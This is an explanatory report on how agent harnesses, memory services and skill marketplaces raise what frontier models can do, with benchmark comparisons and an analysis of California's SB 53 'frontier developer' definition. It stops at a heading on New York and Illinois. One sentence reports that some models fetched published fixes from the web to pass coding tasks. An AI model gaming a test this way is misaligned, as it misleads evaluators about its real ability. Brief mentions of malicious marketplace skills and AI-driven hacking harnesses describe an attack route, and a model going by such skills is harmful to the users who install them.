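# Agent Frameworks, Memory Services and Skill Marketplaces under Frontier AI Law

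## What agent frameworks, memory services and skill marketplaces do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, running commands, looking up information and checking the results. A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text, so other software has to assemble its input, act on its output and keep a record. Much of that software comes from companies and volunteers who have never trained a model. Some publish libraries for building agents (agent frameworks), some store what agents have learned for later use (memory services), and some run public registries where people post instructions for agents to follow (skill marketplaces).

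A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Several governments now have laws addressed to the companies that train these models. Do those laws also apply to people who build software around a model? What legal duties would such a builder have if its software let a model do materially more than the company that trained the model had tested?

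The upstream developer is the company that trained the model an agent runs on. A downstream developer is anyone who adapts or builds on that model, whether by training it further or by adding software around it.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm has installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on a server in the office. One morning the owner sends it a chat message saying that last night's backup failed and asking it to find out why and fix it. The example is fictional, but the steps below follow the order given in *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation.

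The harness, meaning all the software around the model, begins by assembling a prompt. It combines OpenClaw's base prompt, a section on the available skills, the owner's standing files on how the assistant should behave, and any settings for that run. The model has no information about the firm or the tools it can use unless the harness includes it in the prompt. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this assembly "the most consequential engineering decision in any agentic system".

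Next comes memory. OpenClaw keeps it as plain text files in a folder on the owner's server, and one of these has a line saying that the backup disk filled up in March. The harness copies what it needs into the prompt. Space is limited: OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* gives a default cap of 20,000 characters for each standing file that goes into the prompt, and 60,000 for all of them together. (A firm with a hosted memory service would instead send a query over the network and get the matching notes back.)

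The harness also loads a skill for diagnosing backups. A stranger wrote it, and the owner installed it from a public registry some months ago. The harness adds the skill's instructions to the prompt along with everything else.

The harness sends the whole package to the upstream developer's servers as an API call, a request from one program to another. The model returns a plain answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool with specific parameters. Here it returns a tool call for a command that lists the free space on the backup disk. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness intercepts the request, checks that the parameters have the right form, checks whether any rule blocks the command or requires the owner's approval, and then runs it on the office server. The harness adds the output to the transcript and calls the model again. The disk is full, and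 the model's next tool call would delete the oldest backups. An approval request appears on the owner's phone, and the owner taps yes. The cycle repeats until the model returns a plain answer. It can go on for a long time, since OpenClaw's default budget for a single model attempt is 48 hours.

Last, the harness saves the transcript in a database on the server, and a note about the disk goes into the memory file. The next time a backup fails, the harness can add that note to the prompt.

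The owner can cancel the entire run at any of these steps. The last column of the table lists who else could stop it.

| Step | Who wrote the code or text | Who holds the data | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the prompt | OpenClaw's contributors; the owner, for the standing files | The owner | The author of a plug-in that takes over the turn before the model call |
| Retrieve memory | OpenClaw's contributors, for the code; the owner and the agent, for the notes | The owner, or a hosted memory service | The memory service, if there is one |
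| Load the skill | A stranger who published it | The owner has a copy; the marketplace has the listing | The marketplace, if it removes the skill before the owner installs it |
| Call the model | The upstream developer | The upstream developer receives the full prompt | The upstream developer, if its model or servers refuse the request |
| Run the tool call | OpenClaw's contributors and the tool's maker | The owner | Whoever set the blocking rules and approvals (here, the owner) |
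| Write to memory | OpenClaw's contributors, for the code; the agent, for the note | The owner, or a hosted memory service | The memory service, if there is one |

The upstream developer is involved in one of the six rows. It sees the text the harness sends it but nothing else on the server, and it may not know which harness sent the text. OpenClaw's contributors wrote most of the code that ran, but they hold none of the data and cannot halt a run on somebody else's machine. Much of this depends on where the software runs. If the owner had rented the same assistant as an online service, the company running it would hold the transcript and could switch the agent off.

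### Model, harness, framework, memory service, skill

The model is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training fixes these weights, which turn input text into output text.

A harness is everything in an agent except the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) offers a stricter test, with four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running. First, it has a loop in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Second, it gives the model tools that can change something outside the model; read-only tools are not enough. Third, it selects what enters the model's context according to the task, rather than cutting off old text when space runs out. Fourth,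 it has at least one control that works regardless of what the model outputs, such as a cap on tool calls.

Definitions differ on that fourth condition. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines a harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model, so a loop with no limits would qualify, though it would fail de Macedo's test. The broader definition is more useful for deciding who answers for the software, since leaving out the controls shouldn't remove a builder from consideration.

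"Control" covers at least sandboxing and permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and keeps the two separate. A sandbox sets a technical boundary that the agent's commands cannot cross, and permissions determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. In the backup example, a perfect sandbox around the backup disk would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong backups on it.

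Harnesses vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues describe one research harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, with about 100 lines of code, and put OpenAI's Codex at about 1.1 million. A harness builder can therefore be a large company or one person working for a few hours.

Writers use "harness" and "scaffold" loosely. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines an agent harness as "the software scaffold around an agent", which makes the words synonyms. Barbaste and colleagues treat them as near-synonyms and, where they need a distinction, use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it. Other writers use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs and "harness" for what operates during the run. Gertler and colleagues reject that split because, in practice, the software keeps reassembling during the run what was assembled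 before it. "Harness" also has an unrelated meaning. An evaluation harness, such as the one for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, runs a finished agent through test tasks and scores it.

An agent framework is reusable software that developers use to build harnesses. A developer imports a framework into their own program, whereas a person works inside a harness. The distinction has become less clear during 2026. Barbaste and colleagues report that framework makers have begun to ship harnesses, and harness makers have begun to offer theirs as libraries.

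A memory service stores what an agent has learned or been told and feeds it back into later sessions. It may only provide storage and search, but its results go straight into the prompt.

A skill is a packaged set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give a formal definition with four parts:

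S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the condition under which the skill applies, here that the task concerns a failed backup. The policy π is the procedure, here to check the disk, then the passwords, then the log. T is the condition for stopping, such as a successful test backup. R is the interface, the name and parameters by which an agent or another program calls the skill. The definition distinguishes skills fairly well from tools, which are single operations with no procedure in them, and from memories, which record what happened rather than how to do something. Real skills often don't fit the formula neatly. The common format is a text file named SKILL.md, which nine of the eleven harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study can read, and its procedure can be ordinary prose that the model interprets as it works.

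### Why the weights stay the same

Training changes a model's weights, while running the model only reads them. Harnesses, memory stores and skills either add text to the model's prompt or act outside the model, as when a harness runs a command. A firm could therefore run its agent for a year and save thousands of notes to its memory without changing the upstream developer's model file.

The agent may still behave quite differently at the end of that year. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase. Without help, the model must keep track of the project's structure and conventions in one fragile prompt. Stored memory, written skills and a harness that checks each step make the task easier, and the paper attributes many of the largest gains in reliability to changes like these, which don't alter the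 model.

Memory and skills are stored outside the model's weights, so a different model can use them. The notes on the office server are text, which another company's model can read just as well as the first. If one model fails during a run, OpenClaw passes the work to the next model on the owner's list. Its documentation advises users to back up the folder of memory and instruction files so that they can restore the assistant's "mind". Notes in a hosted memory service are portable too if the service lets customers export them or connect a different model.

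This portability has limits. Gertler and colleagues point out that upstream developers do some of their models' later training inside particular harnesses, so the boundary between model and harness is not perfectly sharp. A skill tuned to one model may well work less reliably with another, or require a tool that the new harness lacks. The skill's text is easy to move, but how much of its benefit carries over has to be tested case by case.

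### The industry and five example builders

This industry is no longer small. Barbaste and colleagues found more than two dozen actively maintained coding harnesses in July 2026, besides the ones they studied. Two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenCode, had about 212,000 and 184,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to an announcement that Barbaste and colleagues cite, SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion. Five builders, three real and two hypothetical, cover most of the positions that a company or project can occupy in this market.

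LangChain, a company in San Francisco, maintains open-source framework libraries. Harrison Chase released the first in October 2022, and LangChain put the combined downloads of its two main libraries at 90 million a month in October 2025. In November 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*. Barbaste and colleagues found no trace of LangChain's libraries, or of any other general-purpose framework, in the running code of the eleven harnesses they examined. LangChain's users are presumably mostly businesses building their own agents. The company also ships a harness, Deep Agents, and sells LangSmith, a platform for running and monitoring agents. In August 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026), it added a service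 that operates the underlying infrastructure for its customers. LangChain therefore has considerable control over an agent that runs on its own platform, but none over what a stranger builds with a downloaded library.

OpenClaw, the assistant in the backup example, is an open-source project whose users supply their own access to a model. They can enter an API key, sign in with a subscription or run a model on their own hardware. A nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation, looks after the project and is funded by donations. OpenClaw has no paid tier or hosted service. OpenAI is one of several donors and employs the project's creator, but according to the project's documentation, donors do not own or direct the project. By default, each installation sends the foundation a daily update check with the software version and some details of the machine. The check does not include prompts, messages or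 the names of the models in use, so the foundation knows very little about how people use the software.

The hosted memory service is a hypothetical company whose customers connect their harnesses to it over the network. After each session, the harness sends the company a record. The company's software selects what to keep, stores it, and returns the relevant parts when a later session requests them. The company trains no frontier model and runs no agents. Its customers use models from many upstream developers, and it stores all the customers' notes on its own servers.

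One skill marketplace is skills.sh, a directory owned by the web-hosting company Vercel. In September 2026 the all-time leaderboard of Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* showed a count of 1,522,971, apparently the number of skills listed, and the most popular skill had 3.5 million installs. Vercel wrote that skill, but Anthropic, Microsoft and many individuals also publish there, and the same skills work in competing harnesses. The install command names the publisher's own code repository. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, differs somewhat in that it stores each version a publisher uploads as a permanent record and shows the results of automatic security scans beside it. As of May 2026 OpenClaw let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish there. Open publishing can also let in malicious skills, and Jiang and colleagues describe one campaign that got nearly 1,200 of them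 into a major marketplace.

The fifth builder, also hypothetical, is a security-testing company that sells a proprietary harness. Its engineers have spent two years on software that directs a frontier model to find and exploit weaknesses in a client's network, with the client's permission. The company rents the model through an API and licenses the harness to large firms that want to test themselves. Outsiders cannot inspect the code. Of the five builders, this company is the most likely to own a capability-bearing harness. That term is analytical, not legal, and means a harness, memory store or skill that lets a given model do materially more than it can with the best freely available alternative. The company may also be the only party that knows how much more the model can do with its harness, because the upstream developer tested the model without it.

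## How much the software around a model adds to what it can do

Researchers measure what a harness adds by holding the model fixed, changing the software around it and counting how many tasks the agent completes. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with programming tasks. Some found gains of 20 percentage points or more from the harness alone, while others found almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the groups compared a harness with and how long they let the agents work.

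### Gross gain and net gain

Whether a harness is capability-bearing depends on the model, the tasks, and the budget of time and money for each task. Fix those, and write P(H) for the share of tasks that the model completes with harness H inside the budget. Then:

gross gain = P(H) − P(plain harness)

net gain = P(H) − P(best free alternative)

A plain harness is a simple loop that gives the model a command line and little else. The best free alternative is whichever harness, memory store or skill does best among those anyone can get without paying, excluding H itself. Plain harnesses are free, so the net gain cannot exceed the gross gain. A harness is capability-bearing for that model, those tasks and that budget if its net gain is material. To be material, the gain must at least exceed the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. For a memory store or a skill, H is the agent with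 the memory or skill loaded.

There is no natural threshold for "material". A 5-point rise in success rate from 70% to 75% on routine bug fixes would matter to few people other than the vendor, but the same rise from zero to 5% on a dangerous task could matter a great deal.

A harness can stop being capability-bearing without any change to its code. Its net gain falls to zero once somebody publishes an equally good one for free, and may also do so when a newer model performs just as well in a plain harness. Net gain is still the better guide to a builder's responsibility, because it measures the difference the builder made. If a free program would have given the same person the same result, keeping the builder's harness off the market would prevent very little.

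*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent rewrote a harness over ten rounds while the underlying model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. The starting harness had a single command-line tool and completed 69.7% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. The best rewritten version completed 77.0%, a gross gain of 7.3 percentage points, or six to seven tasks. The starting harness failed on 30.3% of tasks, so the rewriting removed about a quarter of its failures (7.3 ÷ 30.3 ≈ 0.24). OpenAI's Codex harness, which anyone can download, scored 71.9% with the same model, so the net gain is 5.1 points if Codex was the best free alternative.

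Even 5.1 points is probably an overestimate, because Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to rewrite the harness and to score it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the method on a corrected edition of the benchmark, using 45 tasks to rewrite the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final score. Averaged over three models, the score was 63.2% both before and after the rewriting. This version left out the part of the method that borrows ideas from published harnesses, so the test was not an exact repeat. Lin and colleagues also tried their finished harness on a different benchmark, where it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting version. It gained 5.1 to 10.1 points with models from three other companies, but those tests used the original 89 tasks. The evidence therefore points to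 a gain of roughly zero on tasks that were not used in the tuning.

### Comparisons with the model held fixed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among models of similar ability. They tested three models in three harnesses of their own design on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with hidden tests that check the fix. They ran each pairing twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness had no retries, no checking and no way to shorten a long history. The middle one added retries and history compression, and the full one also checked its own work at each step and could return to an earlier state.

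Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4's from 55.0% to 63.5% and Kimi K2.6's from 52.0% to 60.5%. Changing the model inside one harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points, and each of the three models came first in one of the harnesses.

These differences are real, but the study's design favours its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, so the gap between models was likely to be small. The minimal harness also lacked features that free harnesses commonly have, so the gain of 8.5 to 13 points includes some of what a free harness would already provide. The gain from the middle harness to the full one is closer to what the full harness adds beyond a free one. It was 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

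The software around a model can also produce a large gain when the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two settings of one harness. One gives the model the full conversation in order. The other shortens old tool results as the window fills up, and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a window of 20,480 tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and 480 seconds per attempt, the second setting raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the two settings performed similarly on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the gain therefore came from coping with a restriction that a user with a bigger window doesn't face.

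Two larger studies compare harnesses that people actually use. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses, including OpenClaw, with three models on 350 programming tasks, three times each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with each of the other two models. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general office and software tasks, once each, with partial credit. The gap was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 because two of the harnesses worked very badly with that model.

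Two other studies, by contrast, found that the harness made little difference. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks with a 15-minute limit. Each model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was even borderline distinguishable from zero. With 50 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

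*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) has the best control because it reran the same agents with nothing changed. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning an agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference between harnesses of more than 5 points. No harness consistently did better than the others.

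There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently in part because it does not ask a model to continue an answer that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

The conflict among these studies is smaller than it looks. A best-to-worst gap mostly shows how bad the worst harness is. For net gain, the relevant figure is how far the best harness leads the runner-up, which follows from the published scores:

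| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Widest gap within a model (points) | Lead of best harness over runner-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, 7 harnesses | 350 | 10.2 to 24.3 | 1.9 with every model |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 | 5.0 to 39.2 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 | 2 to 8 | 0 (a tie with both models) |
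| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 models, 3 harnesses | 445 | 1.8 to 9.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

In all of these comparisons, switching from a good free harness to the best one would add less than 3 points, and most leads of that size are within the noise. Yao and colleagues found larger leads, up to 13.1 points, on 26 tasks with images and other media, but they ran each task only once, so this is weak evidence. The table covers only harnesses that anyone with access to a model can install, not specialised ones that companies keep to themselves.

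Some of the gains reported for harnesses don't reflect greater ability. When Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw to their benchmark, they asked the model to write out its changes as a patch, and it solved 19.3% of the tasks. Most of the failures were formatting errors. When the agent edited the files directly and the benchmark software produced the patch, the same harness and model solved 71.2%. Cheating can also inflate a score. When Liu and Han let agents use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts, and Liu and Han excluded those runs.

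An average can also hide gains on particular tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. A harness with no net gain on a broad benchmark might therefore still make one dangerous task possible. Liu and Han looked for such differences with two Qwen models and found no set of tasks on which a given harness reliably did better, but each comparison used only a handful of tasks. Assessing a particular danger requires a test of that danger.

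### Do stronger models gain less?

The problem of outside harnesses might shrink with each release if better models need less help. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another (a rank correlation of −0.76). The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores that fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its vendor's harness, while the later Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2%, respectively. The settings for these scores sometimes differed. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's study, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of the three harnesses.

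Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, disputes the pattern, reporting that sensitivity to the harness did not fall steadily as models improved across 432 runs with six models in four tiers of ability. The test used only 24 synthetic tasks. The pattern is also open to doubt more generally, because a model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most 5 points. Shrinking differences on old benchmarks may show only that the benchmarks have become easy.

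Results differ on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues tested harnesses that agents revise as they work, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules the player has to discover. The benchmark scores both progress and efficiency relative to humans. With the revisions, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, both within 2,000 actions per game. The stronger model gained twice as many points. The tasks that worry regulators are more like these games than like routine bug fixes, at least while models mostly fail at those tasks.

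*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models writing harnesses for weaker ones. The weakest models gained the most, and most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary program code. A harness can therefore give a weaker model some of what a stronger one has worked out, even though the weaker model's developer may have found little to worry about when testing it.

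### Gaps that close with more time

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a time limit can distort a comparison of harnesses. Under Terminal-Bench's standard limit, switching harness lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points and that of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini by about 30. When the agents had more time, the gap disappeared for GPT-5.4 and fell to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limit had run out of time.

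In an earlier abstract of the study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Buchanan and colleagues reported a largest gap of 29.9 points. They found that more time closed the gap and called the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". The later figures support that for GPT-5.4. For the smaller model, a 5-point gap remained, which might reflect a difference in what the agent can do or might vanish with still more time.

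If two harnesses differ only in speed, a person using the slower one gets the same result later. By running its own tests for longer, an upstream developer could then learn most of what it needs to estimate the worst that a model can do, without knowing what harnesses outsiders have built. It also means that a short test will understate a model's abilities, and that a harness that looks impressive under a tight time limit may add only speed.

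A faster harness can still be more dangerous, because an attacker who needs to use a software flaw before the owner repairs it cannot wait a week for a slower one. Cost matters too, because someone who pays a tenth as much per attempt can make ten times as many attempts. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another free harness, though the two solved similar numbers of tasks. In Liu and Han's study, different harnesses cost nearly the same with some models, but their costs differed by a factor of three or four with another. A harness could therefore have no net gain if users had unlimited money, but a large one if they had only a few dollars to spend.

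This is why the definition fixes the budget, but few of the studies fully do so. Zheng and colleagues gave every harness an hour per task but let spending vary. With GLM 5.1, the lowest-scoring harness cost $86 to run on the whole benchmark and the highest-scoring one cost $389. The extra $303 may account for some of the 10.2-point difference between their scores.

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of other uses for the same budget, comparing a rewritten harness with five attempts at each task in an unchanged one, on ordinary command-line tasks. When the benchmark's own tests picked out a successful attempt, five tries raised the average score from 67.6% to 82.0%, while the rewritten harness reached 69.7% on a single try. When the agent had to choose among its own attempts without the tests, repeated tries still scored higher, at 72.3% against 67.4%. The advantage of repeated tries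 was therefore much larger when success could be reliably recognised. For some dangerous tasks that is easy, because it only requires checking whether a program runs. For others, nobody can tell which of five answers is right, and a harness that checks answers well could be worth more.

### What memory and skills add

Most comparisons swap whole harnesses, so they can't show what a memory service or a skill contributes. Lin and colleagues added each component of their rewritten harness separately to the plain starting version. The memory component consisted of 12 lessons from earlier attempts, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. Memory alone raised the score from 69.7% to 75.3%, compared with 73.0% for the new tools and 71.9% for the new control code. The new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. Memory helped most on the 30 hardest tasks, where it raised the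 score from 51.7% to 63.3%.

That controlled test of accumulated memory has an important weakness, which is that the lessons came from attempts at the same 89 tasks that produced the score. A firm whose agent does similar work every week might well see gains like these, but a user who applies the same memory to a new kind of task might see none.

The ARC-AGI-3 experiment tests memory separately from skills, but tests skills and tools together. Wang and colleagues started with a harness built for visual games, then let the agent write and revise its own memory during play, and finally let it write skills, tools and small control scripts as well.

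| Harness during play | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and scripts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Memory, skills and tools produced large gains by the standards of this field. Memory raised one model's score by 16.0 points and the other's by 4.8. Skills and tools added a further 18.2 points for the first model and 12.3 for the second. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 after it wrote tools to help it explore.

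The agents wrote this material for the game they were playing, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether it would help a different agent in a different game, which is the kind of transfer skill marketplaces depend on. The gains also fade quickly as models improve. Wang and colleagues note that the memory-only harness reportedly achieves perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0. Extra skills would not raise that model's scores.

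### Hacking: XBOW, AISLE and Semgrep

Coding benchmarks provide little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the best-known evidence on those comes from companies with something to sell. XBOW sells an automated service that tests clients' systems for security holes, so it closely resembles the hypothetical security-testing company. Its report *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, August 2025) said that OpenAI's new model had transformed XBOW's product. But OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-5 roughly equal to its earlier model o3 at hacking exercises, and unable to complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided.

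XBOW compared GPT-5 in its harness with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models in the same harness. With GPT-5, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The agent also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time, and the median number of steps needed to produce a working attack fell from 24 to 17. XBOW did not measure how much its harness added to GPT-5, though the headline can be read as saying that the harness doubled what the model could do.

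| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking exercises | o3, about the same as GPT-5 | About the same as o3 |
| XBOW's benchmark, XBOW's harness | Sonnet and Gemini mixture, 55% | 79% |
| XBOW's benchmark, plain harness | No figure | No figure |

All of XBOW's figures therefore show the effect of changing the model. The gross gain from the harness would be the 79% minus the missing figure at the bottom right, and calculating the net gain would require another run with the best free hacking harness. The difference between XBOW's results and OpenAI's can't replace the missing figure, because the two companies used different tasks and different earlier models.

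The report is still some evidence about harnesses. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had done little for them and GPT-5 did a great deal, although OpenAI's tests had put the two models level. If both accounts are right, XBOW's harness brought out a difference that OpenAI's tests missed, and an upstream developer could miss a similar difference with a later model. OpenAI's own report on GPT-5 allowed for this, describing its results as likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better software around the model could raise them substantially. That is a plausible explanation of XBOW's experience, but XBOW sells the software and has an obvious reason to prefer it.

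AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, made the broader claim in April 2026 that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, replied that AISLE's models had been shown where to look. This objection is serious because recognising a flaw in a short, preselected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program, and leaves out much of the work a system is supposed to do. If AISLE's software chose the code without knowing the answer, that choice would count as part of the harness's contribution, but if a person who knew the answer chose it, the result mainly shows that the models could do the last step.

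Both companies have a stake in the answer. AISLE benefits if customers believe that models are interchangeable and that the value lies in the system around them. Semgrep sells its own products for finding vulnerabilities and gains little from praise of another vendor's system. But Semgrep's objection doesn't depend on its motives, and a test on whole programs could settle it.

### Which of the five builders has a capability-bearing harness?

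Zhang and colleagues cite LangChain's report that changes to the prompt, the control code and the checking of results raised its Deep Agents harness from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the model fixed. This 13.7-point gain is over LangChain's own earlier version and doesn't establish a lead over other free harnesses. They also note that the harness scored lower with a model other than the one LangChain had tuned it for. The result is even weaker evidence about LangChain's libraries, since the net gain from software other people build with them could be any size.

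Direct tests suggest that OpenClaw does not consistently outperform other harnesses. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it came second with all three models, 1.9 points behind Hermes each time. In Harness-Bench, it had the highest score with GPT-5.6 Sol, by 1.5 points in a single run, but trailed another harness with every other model. OpenClaw is a good free harness for ordinary work, so it belongs in the baseline that a commercial builder has to beat.

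The hosted memory service is harder to classify, because its software may add little while the notes stored in it add a lot. If a customer has stored a year of lessons about one narrow task, those notes could make a model much more capable at that task, and neither the customer nor the company hosting them might know. The experiments above suggest this is possible but don't show that it is common, because they used memories from repeated work on a few dozen tasks rather than the mixed notes of a business.

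Each skill on skills.sh would need its own test against the best free skill for the same job, and nobody is going to test all of the about 1.5 million listed. Most probably add nothing material to what a strong model can do. A popular free skill that works well also soon attracts free imitators, and its net gain shrinks as they improve.

The security-testing company is still the most likely of the five, though this judgement rests more on design than on measurement. Its tasks are hard, models still have room to improve at them, and the software took two years of specialised work. The company could test this by running the same model several times in its own harness and in the best free one, with equal time and money, on networks not used in development. It would also need to raise the limits until neither agent improved further, to see whether its software added ability or only speed. Outsiders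 cannot run this test without the company's code, and a vendor can easily leave the result out of what it publishes. XBOW's published results, for example, include many figures but not this comparison.

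## "Frontier developer" in the California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three place their main duties on a "frontier developer". Whether LangChain, OpenClaw or any other builder has duties under these laws depends almost entirely on whether it meets the definition of that term.

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,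 or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a small builder that met the basic definition would have duties but face no such penalty for ignoring them.

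### SB 53's definition, applied to the five builders

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power in the training to meet the law's threshold.

SB 53 does not define "person", but companies and nonprofits are persons in ordinary legal usage. LangChain, Vercel, the OpenClaw Foundation and the two hypothetical companies all meet this element. OpenClaw's volunteer contributors are a harder case because each is a person, but a scattered group of strangers may not count as one.

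SB 53 does not define training either, but its definition of a model weight is a good guide because it describes a number in the model that "is adjusted through training". The five builders' frameworks, harnesses, memory stores and skills do not adjust those numbers. The words "initiated the training" extend the element to training runs that are still under way, and perhaps to a company that pays another to train a frontier model for it. Neither situation arises in the five examples.

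A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Many of the models that run inside the five builders' products probably qualify, though an OpenClaw user who runs a small model at home may not be using a frontier model. But this element describes the model, and a company doesn't become a model's developer by renting it.

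Only computing power used for training counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A popular harness can cause an enormous amount of computing without training anything. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it processes, so it would pass 10^26 operations after about 500 trillion tokens. Training with 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, assuming a price of $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

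None of the five builders meets the second or fourth element of the definition. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, likewise concludes from the same wording in New York's law that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The law does not expressly exempt these companies, so the conclusion rests on the definition alone.

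A builder doesn't become a frontier developer just because it has ties to one. SB 53 adds a company's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. If OpenAI controlled the OpenClaw Foundation instead of just donating to it, this rule would add OpenAI's revenue to the foundation's, but the foundation still wouldn't be a frontier developer because it hasn't trained any models.

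### Where New York and Illinois differ

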